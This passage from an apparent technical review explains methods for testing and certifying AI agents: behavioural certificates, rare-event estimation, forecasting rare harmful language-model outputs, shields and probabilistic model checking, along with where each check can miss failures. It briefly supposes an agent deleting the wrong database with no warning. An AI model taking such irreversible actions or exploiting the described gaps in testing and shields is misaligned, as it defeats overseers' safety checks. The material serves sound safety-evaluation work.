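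They decided where to put the objects only after testing the transitions. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed. The agent took a nearly optimal route when its task was to fetch the key and unlock the door, but it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops when its task was to fetch the pen and write on the paper.

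The agent could therefore find its way in a region where its bets had been accurate, but not in one where they had been poor. This is useful because it links the certificates to behaviour outside the bets. But the experiment can't show that agents tend to understand critical transitions, or that the method can find them, because the researchers chose the door's location so that its transition would be a certified one. To test either claim, they would have to place the door first and then check whether the agent earned a certificate for its transition.

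Even the link to behaviour rests on little data, since Lu and colleagues show one layout for each task and give no success rates. The agent may also have visited the certified region more often, in which case a count of its visits might have predicted the same outcome. A stronger test would place the objects at random many times and check whether certificates predict success better than visit counts.

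Lu and colleagues conclude that their method separates mastery from "fragile heuristics". However, the agent used the same planner and world model in both tasks, and the model was simply less accurate around the pen and paper.

### Finding the true probability

Lu and colleagues require the auditor to know P. They defend this requirement by pointing out that they use P only to decide whether to issue the certificate, not to estimate what the agent believes. They hope to develop criteria that rely on behaviour alone.

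Uncertainty in a measured probability can change the verdict. In the nine-trial test of the rusted hatch, the ideal agent's limits were 0.574 and 0.722. If the auditor has seen the hatch open on 62 of 100 pushes, the 95% confidence interval for P runs from 0.525 to 0.715, so P might lie below the lower limit. If the hatch has opened on 620 of 1,000 pushes, the interval runs from 0.590 to 0.650, entirely within the limits. A cautious auditor could issue the certificate only in the second case.

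Rare hazards take far more data to measure. If the lock jams 1 time in 100, the auditor would have to open the door about 9,500 times to estimate that probability to within 0.002.

A simulator avoids this work, but its probabilities may not match those of the real world. Suppose the simulated hatch works 62% of the time and the real one 40%. An agent trained in the simulator could learn the 62% figure and still pass, because the auditor would be using it too. Lu and colleagues accept that their certificate is an audit limited to what a trusted test environment can verify.

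### Hazards that cannot be undone

Like Theorem 1, the method requires every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out permanent damage. Lu and colleagues treat this assumption as standard and don't discuss what it excludes. Their proof requires only that the agent can always get back eventually, but they state a stricter condition, that a finite series of actions is certain to reach each state. Our maze fails the stricter condition because no fixed series of actions is certain to end with the key in the agent's hand.

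One remedy is a simulator that resets after each accident. The auditor can then ask about many trials of a lock that jams permanently. No lock has to jam during the test, because the auditor uses only the agent's first action. But the agent must know about the resets. If it believes a jam is permanent, it will consider two jams in a row impossible and bet accordingly.

Another option is to use goals that end with the first accident. Cifuentes studies bets between a run of successes and a run of failures, and one such bet suits the lock:

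- turn left now, then open the door s times in a row without a jam; or
- turn right now, then have the lock jam the first time the door is opened.

The chance of success is (1 − P)^s for turning left and P for turning right. Neither option requires the agent to act after a jam, so the bet still makes sense if jams are permanent. An agent that puts the risk at exactly 1 in 100 should turn left for every s up to 458 and right from 459. An agent that thinks jams never happen always turns left. Cifuentes proves results only for environments where every state is reachable, so covering permanent jams would require extending the theory.

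### A choice without its execution

A certificate based on first turns doesn't show that the agent can carry out its plan. Letting the agent finish the probe goal would add little evidence because, as Cifuentes showed, an agent that moves at random after the first turn does as well as any other. To test execution, the auditor could place the agent in front of the locked door with the key in hand, give it an ordinary goal with a deadline, and see how often it succeeds.

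Lu and colleagues suggest using certified transitions as building blocks for longer tasks, assuming the agent plans with the knowledge its bets reveal. The agents in their experiments do, because the researchers built them that way. For a trained neural network, someone would have to show this separately.

The agent must also be able to take in the probe goals, which are extremely long when written out in full. The researchers could give their own planner a shortcut for comparing such bets, but a robot trained to fetch objects may have no way of receiving one of these goals.

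Lu and colleagues recommend training agents on probe goals to enlarge the set of certified transitions, but this might also spoil the test. An agent could learn the correct first turns without using the probability anywhere else, like the agent that looked up its bets in a table. An auditor could guard against this by keeping some kinds of bet out of training.

### Random choices and grouped states

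The theorem covers only deterministic agents. Lu and colleagues plan to extend it to agents that choose at random, using statistical tests of their choices. Cifuentes proved a bound for such agents, but using it requires many questions. If an agent turns left 60% of the time, the auditor has to repeat the question nearly 100 times to be confident that the agent favours the left. At that rate, a test with 100 different goals could take close to 10,000 questions for a single transition.

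The method also requires a finite set of states that the auditor can tell apart. Lu and colleagues didn't test it on web tasks, where nobody can list all the states. An auditor could group similar situations and treat each group as one state, but each transition probability would then be an average over the group, which can hide the same kind of failure that an average score can.

Suppose submitting a form works 95% of the time if the user's session is active and 50% of the time if it has expired. If 80% of sessions are active, the average success rate is 86%. An agent that believes the rate is always 86% would pass a test on the whole group, although it is wrong about both situations and badly wrong about expired sessions. The auditor could split the group, but would first have to know that it matters whether the session has expired.

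### What a missing certificate means

An auditor may refuse an agent a certificate because the agent has a false belief or because it plans badly. For example, two agents might both turn right on all nine bets about the rusted hatch, and neither would get a certificate. The first plans perfectly but believes that the hatch works 95% of the time. The second knows the correct figure, 62%, but follows a crude rule of always betting on more successes because success is more likely than failure. More practice with the hatch would help the first agent but not the second.

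For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claims about uncertified transitions. In their experiments, they know that the agents plan well, so they can attribute failures to the world model. An auditor who sees only an agent's choices can't do this. Comparing several kinds of bet may help, since a false belief should lead to the same wrong estimate each time, while a planning error often won't. Richens and colleagues note that researchers might also find the missing knowledge by examining the agent's internal activity.

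A small error can also cause a refusal. In the 20-state world, the agents failed 92.7% of the tests at 100 trials and δ = 0.01, but if sampling noise explains the pass rates, their estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average. An error of that size might not affect any decision the agent makes. The auditor should therefore report the limits implied by the agent's bets along with the verdict, so that a developer can tell a small error from a serious one.

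### Certified transitions and critical transitions

Like a uniform guarantee, a certificate doesn't distinguish what is critical from what is irrelevant. It shows that an agent knows how a transition behaves, but it doesn't show whether anything depends on that transition. For example, a certificate for a cupboard the agent never needs to open looks the same as one for the only door out of the room.

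The researchers chose the 100 transitions at random, so the reported pass rates don't measure how well agents know critical transitions. They also left out transitions with probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the sample contains no hazards as rare as the lock that jams one time in 100. At 100 trials and δ = 0.10, an agent that knew critical transitions no better than the rest would earn certificates for three particular ones only 2.5% of the time (0.292³).

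Lu and colleagues expect agents to do better than this on the transitions that a task depends on, because performing the task well requires accurate knowledge of them. This is plausible for an agent that has practised opening the door thousands of times. Their experiments don't test the idea, though, because the agents learned from random steps without any task. The idea is also least likely to hold for critical states that rarely come up in training.

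An auditor therefore needs a list of critical transitions from another source, and should settle it before testing starts. Testing ten transitions with 100 trials each then takes only 1,000 questions, compared with 200,000 for all 2,000 possible transitions in the 20-state world. The auditor should also publish the tested transitions that were not certified. Otherwise, a developer who doesn't find the door transition in the results can't tell whether the agent failed there or the auditor didn't test it.

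## Measuring failure in states that are rarely reached

A certificate for the locked door shows that an agent has learned how the lock behaves, but not how often the agent fails when it has to open the door. A tester has to watch the agent at the door many times to measure that. If ordinary runs seldom reach the door, this can take millions of runs, so researchers have developed several methods that need fewer.

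### The rule of three

Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent's probability of failing in a critical state is below 1 in 1,000. The tester observes no failures in N independent visits to the state. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N.

To rule out a given value of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough visits to bring this chance down to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N × log(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

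p ≈ 3/N

If a tester sees no failures in N visits to a state, the *rule of three* puts the failure probability there below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 visits without a failure. If only one run in 500 reaches the state, the tester needs about 1.5 million runs. Starting every run in the state reduces this to about 3,000.

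Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a failure probability of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, gets through 3,000 visits without a failure only 22% of the time. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs about 4,700 visits.

### What a restart leaves out

A test that starts an agent directly in a critical state leaves out the history that would normally precede it, and that history can affect the agent's choice. A language-model agent, for example, normally reaches a critical step after a long conversation that includes its own earlier mistakes. The taxi model trained on random walks tended to lose track of its location on long, unusual routes, so a test that placed it at each intersection after a short trip would probably have missed many of its errors.

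Suppose that in one in ten arrivals at the door, the agent has dropped the key earlier. It fails in 1% of these cases, because it sometimes acts as if the key were still on the floor, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure probability at the door is 1 in 1,000, but a tester who always starts it there with no dropped key in its history will never see a failure.

A better method is to save a copy of the whole situation, including the agent's memory, whenever an ordinary run reaches the door. About 50,000 ordinary runs would produce 100 copies, and restarting from each one 30 times would give 3,000 visits. These visits are not independent, because they share only 100 histories. If 1% of arrivals have a particular kind of history, there is a 37% chance that none of the copies has it.

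The ordinary runs also show how often the agent reaches the door. The tester needs this figure to work out the risk per run, which in this example is 1/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 500,000.

### Importance sampling

To use restarts, the tester must know which state to start in. If the danger is spread over many situations, the tester can use *importance sampling*, drawing hard situations more often than they occur in use and then giving their results less weight.

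Let u(x) be the probability of situation x in use, and g(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. Let c be 1 if the agent fails in a run and 0 if it succeeds. After N runs:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ c × u(x)/g(x), summed over all runs

Each run is weighted by the ratio u(x)/g(x). If the tester draws a situation 100 times too often, each result from it counts a hundredth as much, so the weighting cancels the oversampling on average.

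Suppose the lock is frozen in one run in 500. The agent fails in 5% of those runs and never otherwise, so its true failure probability is 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001. A tester who draws a frozen lock half the time gives those runs a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have a frozen lock and about 25 of those fail. The estimate is 25 × 0.004/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about a fifth of the estimate. The same precision would take about 250,000 ordinary runs.

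The method underestimates the failure probability if the tester's sampler omits a condition under which the agent fails. Suppose the key is bent in one run in 1,000, and the agent always fails when it is. This raises the true failure probability from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. If the sampler produces only straight keys, the estimate stays at 0.0001, about one-eleventh of the true value, and the standard error does not account for the missing cases.

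A sampler that proposes bent keys very rarely is little help. If it draws a bent key once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it 99.9% of the time. When a bent key turns up, it has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 1. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are far too low.

One safeguard is to draw half the runs from ordinary use. Then no weight can exceed 2, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 39% chance of including a bent key.

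### Learning from weaker agents

A tester also has to find out which situations are hard. Early versions of an agent during training fail much more often than the final one, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network on those early failures to predict how likely a given starting situation is to end in failure.

To search for a failure, they drew a batch of ordinary starting situations, ran the agent from the one the predictor rated riskiest, and repeated this until the agent failed. They also used the predictor to estimate the failure probability through importance sampling. In theory, the most efficient sampler multiplies each situation's ordinary frequency by the square root of its failure probability, so a situation four times as likely to end in failure gets a multiplier twice as large.

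The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The table gives the number of runs each method needed.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure probability, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
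| Estimating the failure probability, guided by the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

Training the humanoid agent took just under 300,000 runs. A random test of the same size would still have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36.

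The predictor made finding a humanoid failure about 3,000 times faster, but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. A search can stop at the first failure, while an accurate estimate has to cover every important way of failing.

The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if they don't, and that if the predictor underrates the risk of failure in some situations, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They suggest running a random test alongside the guided one, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

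The assumption is doubtful for critical states that only a skilled agent reaches. In the maze, an early version that can't pick up the key never gets to try opening the locked door. Its training record would contain no failures at that step, even if the final agent handles it badly.

### Dangerous traffic for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main obstacle to safe self-driving is that dangerous events are rare and the number of possible traffic situations is enormous. They call this the *curse of rarity* and say it also occurs in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

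*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses importance sampling to make dangerous traffic more common in tests. The surrounding cars mostly drive as people do, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a known probability. Each test's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the manoeuvre's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test.

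Training this network is difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and adds only noise to the training signal. The researchers therefore estimated the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second, and trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible. In their basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of time steps from the training data.

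In this test, the simulated car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary traffic and once in 312 in the dangerous traffic. Estimating the true crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary drives but only 91,000 dangerous ones on average. The weighted results matched those from 234 million simulated ordinary drives, including for different types of crash.

A sampler can produce more crashes and still give a worse estimate of the crash rate. This happened in a variant of the method in which the network learned only from manoeuvres it was currently choosing. The crash rate rose during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the true crash rate. The version that worked chose its training manoeuvres by a fixed rule that continued to explore.

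Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary traffic. Nobody could drive 20 million tests on a track to check these estimates, so confidence in them depends mainly on the simulated results. The researchers varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not conditions such as the weather, so the tests would not reveal whether the car's cameras fail in fog.

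### Counting near misses

Another way to reduce the number of runs needed is to record how close each one came to failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive and estimates how often it falls below a safety threshold. This measure distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful drive, although neither ends in a crash.

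With such a measure, a tester can also use *splitting*, which breaks one rare event into several common ones. Suppose one drive in ten comes within four seconds of a collision, one in ten of those comes within two seconds, and so on through six levels, the last being a crash. The crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester saves the drives that reach each level and continues copies of them to see how many reach the next. With 1,000 drives per level, this takes 6,000 drives instead of millions.

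Splitting works only when near misses come before failures. There may be none before an agent deletes the wrong database, because an agent that misunderstands the situation can go straight from normal behaviour to an irreversible mistake.

### Testing where the choice matters most

If the tester has a complete model of the environment, they can calculate which states to test. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) compute an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on the probability of staying safe from each state. The optimistic bound is the probability if the agent makes the best possible choice in every state not yet tested, and the pessimistic bound is the probability if it makes the worst.

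They rank states by how much the agent's choice can change the optimistic bound:

rank of s = (highest optimistic bound after any action in s) − (lowest optimistic bound after any action in s)

This measure is similar to the gap between the best and worst action values, but it uses safety instead of the total score. The tester looks up which action the agent chooses in each of the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions in those states from the model, and recalculates the bounds and the ranking. A state is safe once its pessimistic bound reaches the required level, and unsafe once its optimistic bound falls below that level.

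The map with the door and the ledge shows how much testing this can save. Before any test, the pessimistic bound is 0 everywhere, because the worst possible agent would walk to the ledge and step off. The ledge has a rank of 1, because stepping back keeps the agent safe and stepping off doesn't. All other states have a rank of 0, because the agent can still behave safely after any choice it makes there.

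The tester therefore starts with the ledge. If the agent steps back, this single test shows that it can never fall, wherever it is on the map. If it steps off, the corner next to the ledge gets a rank of 1, and the tester checks whether the agent ever moves from there to the ledge.

Pranger and colleagues tried this in a small grid with 196 states, where slippery tiles surround a pool of lava. By checking the agent's choice in 33 states, they classified all the states: 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they tested states in random order, they had to check almost all of them. This agent had always started training from the same place. Another agent, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

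One study used a 25,517-state model of a drone flying between buildings to test policies that other researchers had designed to be safe. At the two highest levels of wind noise, it found 15 and 775 states in which the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed.

For a skiing video game with about 2.2 million states, researchers grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. If any test failed, they marked the whole group as unsafe; otherwise, they marked it as safe. With groups of about 25 states, this cut the number of tests by a factor of up to five, but it removed the guarantee, because if only one state in a group of 25 is unsafe, testing five at random will miss it 80% of the time.

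The full method proves safety, but only for the model. It also requires a deterministic policy without memory, which excludes most language-model agents.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Nobody has a complete model of what people might ask a language model, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one.

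Asking a query once shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Jones and colleagues measure the query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sometimes calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and otherwise they estimate it by sampling many answers. Even if the model refuses in every answer a tester sees, p can be small but above zero.

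They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for the riskiest queries:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

This straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends the line to rarer queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 10 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, the riskiest in 100 has 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻². The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending this pattern gives a forecast of 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 32% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures.

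Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

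The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 28% of forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, that 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method also assumes that queries in use resemble those in the sample, and attackers can easily violate that assumption. Even without attackers, a developer may learn little from the method about a rare critical state. If one query in 50,000 leads to that state, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such query 98% of the time. The forecast would then be based entirely on the risks of other queries.

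### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied even rarer events in a setting where they could check their estimates. They fed random text to language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a given word or word fragment would be the model's top prediction. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times.

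"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce a rare output, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The best extrapolation method splits each recorded activity pattern into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

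Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but it requires finding inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and outputs but judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no trigger and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. This removed the zeros, but a developer who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities.

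Parulekar and Liu also applied splitting to the model's internal activity, measuring a near miss by how far the target output was from first place. The resulting estimates were less biased than those from recombining parts, which tended to be too high. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the other. Recombining did better when underestimates were treated as much worse, as they may be in a safety test, because it tended to overestimate.

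These experiments concern single words from very small models, not the actions of an agent. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then reweight the results. Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities.

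### What a tester must know beforehand

All of these methods replace some of the runs with prior knowledge, and each can miss failures that this knowledge doesn't cover.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | realistic tasks | failures much rarer than 3 in N runs |
| Restarts in a critical state | a list of such states and realistic histories | unlisted states and unusual histories |
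| Importance sampling | how often each situation occurs in use, and which are likely to be hard | failures the sampler rarely or never proposes |
| Search guided by weaker agents | failures recorded during training | failures that weaker agents don't share |
| Splitting | a measure of near misses and a way to copy runs | failures without near misses |
| Ranking by a model | every transition probability and a safety rule | hazards missing from the model |
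| Extrapolation from a sample | representative queries and the failure probability of each | rare kinds of query missing from the sample |

For a robot in a small, well-understood building, ranking states with a model is the obvious choice, because a few dozen tests may be enough to show whether the robot fails in any state. No such model exists for a language-model agent that handles customer accounts, but its developer can save copies of real conversations just before critical steps, such as deleting an account, and restart the agent from them in a test system.

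In either case, the tester should also run some ordinary tasks, because these require the fewest assumptions. If 10,000 ordinary runs produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the agent's total failure probability. This bound is far too loose to exclude a catastrophe that happens once in a million runs, but it covers failures that nobody thought to include in a list of critical states.

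## From certified states to a claim about a whole deployment

A developer who has tested an agent in its critical states still has to work out how often it will fail in use. Suppose a robot opens a locked door in every run, crawls through a hatch in one run in five and passes a ledge in one run in 20. Tests in each place have put an upper limit on its chance of failing there. The developer can combine these limits with the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances:

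chance that a run fails ≤ Σ r(s) × f(s) + R, summed over the listed critical states

Here r(s) is the chance that a run reaches state s, and f(s) is the upper limit on the agent's chance of failing once it is there. R is the *remainder*, the chance of a failure anywhere else.

| State | Chance of reaching it | Limit on failure there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hatch | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
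| Ledge | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The three states contribute 0.003 in total. The limit is 20 times as high at the ledge as at the door, but the robot goes to the ledge a twentieth as often.

The formula works even if the failures are related. If one fault makes the robot fail at both the door and the hatch in the same run, the sum counts that run twice, so the bound is higher than it needs to be but never too low. If a run can visit a state several times, r(s) must be the expected number of visits. The limits f(s) must come from watching the agent act, because a transition certificate shows only what the agent has learned about transitions.

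### The remainder

The total is incomplete without R. If the robot never fails outside the three listed states in 1,000 ordinary runs, the rule of three puts R below 0.003, and adding that bound doubles the total to 0.006. With only 300 such runs, R could be as high as 0.01, more than three quarters of the total.

If the robot didn't fail in those 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester could conclude directly that its overall failure rate is below 0.003, without separate tests at the door, hatch or ledge. Adding up local limits can't improve on this figure as long as the same runs are the only evidence about the remainder. To get a lower figure, the developer has to limit R in some other way, for example by preventing the robot from doing anything dangerous elsewhere.

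Local limits are more useful when the mix of tasks changes. If half of all runs start to pass the ledge, its contribution rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the total for the listed states becomes 0.012. The developer can calculate this without new tests at the ledge, provided the robot behaves there as it did before. The direct bound of 0.003 no longer applies, and the developer can't adjust it using that figure alone.

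Combining the limits also lowers the overall confidence. If each of the three limits and the limit on R holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold is only 80%. For 95% overall, each must hold with 98.75% confidence, which changes the 3/N in the rule of three to about 4.4/N. The tester then needs about 4,380 visits to the door, 880 to the hatch and 220 to the ledge, all without a failure. The developer also needs upper limits on the chances of reaching each state, unless the developer can control those chances.

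The 5,480 tests can be divided more effectively. If every test takes the same effort and the robot never fails, the total contribution of the listed states is smallest when the number of tests in each state is proportional to the square root of r(s). This means about 3,280 tests at the door, 1,470 at the hatch and 730 at the ledge, and it reduces the contribution from 0.003 to 0.0022.

### Small errors over many steps

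A developer might use a world model to predict the agent's success on a long task instead of testing the agent on it. Small errors in the model can add up over the task. An error of at most Δ per step can change the chance of success over n steps by at most nΔ, according to the bound of Lu and colleagues described earlier.

To see why, we can run the model and the real environment side by side with the same policy, arranging the randomness so that the two runs separate at each step with probability at most Δ. By the union bound, they separate within n steps with probability at most nΔ. If they don't separate, both runs have the same outcome.

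With Δ = 0.01 and 20 steps, the actual success rate could be as low as 75% when the predicted rate is 95%. At 100 steps, the bound reaches 1 and no longer constrains the success rate. A slightly tighter version, 1 − (1 − Δ)ⁿ, gives 0.18 for 20 steps and 0.63 for 100.

A transition certificate doesn't bound Δ by itself, because it covers only one possible next state. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that it keeps hold of the key 95% of the time but is completely wrong about where the key lands when it drops. Its prediction for "pick up" is then off by 0.05 in total variation distance, although the certified probability is exact. To bound Δ, an auditor would have to check the other outcomes too.

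The proof by Lu and colleagues also yields a finer bound, which they don't state. This bound multiplies the error in each state by the expected number of visits to that state and adds the results, while the simple bound multiplies the worst error by the number of steps. Suppose a 20-step task has 18 ordinary steps with an error of 0.001 each and two critical steps with an error of 0.02 each. The simple bound is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and the finer one is 0.018 + 0.04 = 0.058. Halving the error at the two critical steps would reduce the finer bound to 0.038. Accurate knowledge of a few states can therefore support a prediction about a whole task, but only if there is some limit on the errors in the other states the agent visits.

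### Shields

A developer can also reduce the remainder by restricting what the agent may do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a *shield* for learning agents, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The controller must leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds. If it opened the valve at 94 litres and nothing flowed out, three seconds at 2 litres per second would fill the tank. The shield therefore doesn't let the controller open the valve above 93 litres.

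To find such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the move that is worst for the controller. They calculate all the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to another such state. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

This method needs a precise safety rule, a way to observe the quantities in the rule, and a simplified model of the environment. The model doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must include everything the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the safety rule can be broken only after the environment does something the model excludes. For example, if the model excludes an inflow of 3 litres per second but the real tank can receive it, the tank may overflow despite the shield.

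On the map with the ledge, a shield would stop the agent from stepping off whether or not it knew about the fall, and would not teach it about the fall. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that an agent trained behind the second kind of shield may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Shields have become easier to build for small environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a grid world and computes the shield once, before training. Its examples include a slippery cliff beside lava and a room in which an opponent chases the agent.

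### Shields with uncertain probabilities

In many environments, no action is completely safe, so a shield has to limit the probability of an accident. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do this without knowing the transition probabilities. They sample each action in each state many times and calculate an interval for every transition probability. They then build the shield for the worst values within these intervals.

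The calculation relies on a kind of certificate, a function β that assigns each state an upper limit on the chance of an accident from there, provided the agent acts as safely as it can. In an unsafe state, β must be 1. In every other state, the agent must have at least one action for which:

β(s) ≥ the highest expected value of β(s′) that the intervals allow

If this holds in every state, the limits are valid, because each one accounts for the worst that can happen at the next step.

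Suppose wind now makes the ledge dangerous even for a careful agent. When the agent steps back, it falls with a probability between 0.01 and 0.04. Then β is 1 for the floor below, 0.04 for the ledge, and 0 for the other places, where the agent can stay away from the ledge. If the developer allows a 1% chance of a fall per run, the shield can let the agent go to the ledge with a probability of only 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. An agent that goes and returns has used up its allowance and can't go again.

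Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested these shields on two versions of each of three small environments, including a simplified Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Their shields met the required safety level, while shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often missed it when there were few or moderately many samples. However, with few samples, agents using the robust shields earned lower rewards, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield.

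The case for the method rests mainly on the proof, because the measured safety rates are weak evidence on their own. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 7%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible. An environment with 100 states and five actions has up to 50,000 possible transitions. For all their intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must be much wider than it would need to be alone. After 1,000 samples of an action without a fall, the interval would still allow a fall with probability 0.014 per step, or a 25% chance of at least one fall in 20 steps. With 20,000 samples, the 20-step chance drops to 1.4%, but sampling every action in every state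 that often takes 10 million samples.

The researchers avoid this problem by assuming either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards that violate the assumption.

### Checking a trained policy against a model

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates how often a finished policy will fail in a given model, without restricting what the agent does. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state and use the policy to get the probability of each action. They add every state that these actions could lead to to the model, and repeat this until they find no new states. A program called a model checker can then calculate the exact probability of an event, such as a collision, in the resulting model.

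The method works with neural networks of any size, because it only needs to query the policy. It requires a policy without memory and a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states and actions. The largest models tested, one with 40,960 states and another with 892,165 transitions, each took about 22 minutes on an ordinary computer. The method would easily handle our maze, which has 2,736 states, but not a language-model agent, whose states nobody can list.

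A result from Gross and Spieker shows that testing an agent with its randomness turned off can miss failures. In a model based on the video game Crazy Climber, the policy had no chance of a collision if it always took its most likely action. When they included every action the policy might take, the probability of a collision was 1. The calculation had no time limit, so even a small risk at each step could have made an eventual collision certain.

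### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to much more capable systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI could affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines what counts as acceptable;
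- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model in this programme belongs to the verifier, whereas Richens and colleagues infer one from the agent's choices. The verifier's model doesn't have to describe everything, but it should cover all the effects that matter for the specification, and any simplifications should be conservative.

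The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of this model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an accident over 1,000 steps is at most 0.001 in the model. If the model's predictions are off by 0.0001 per step, the real chance could be as high as 0.101. The proof would still be correct, but nearly all of that 0.101 would come from the model's errors.

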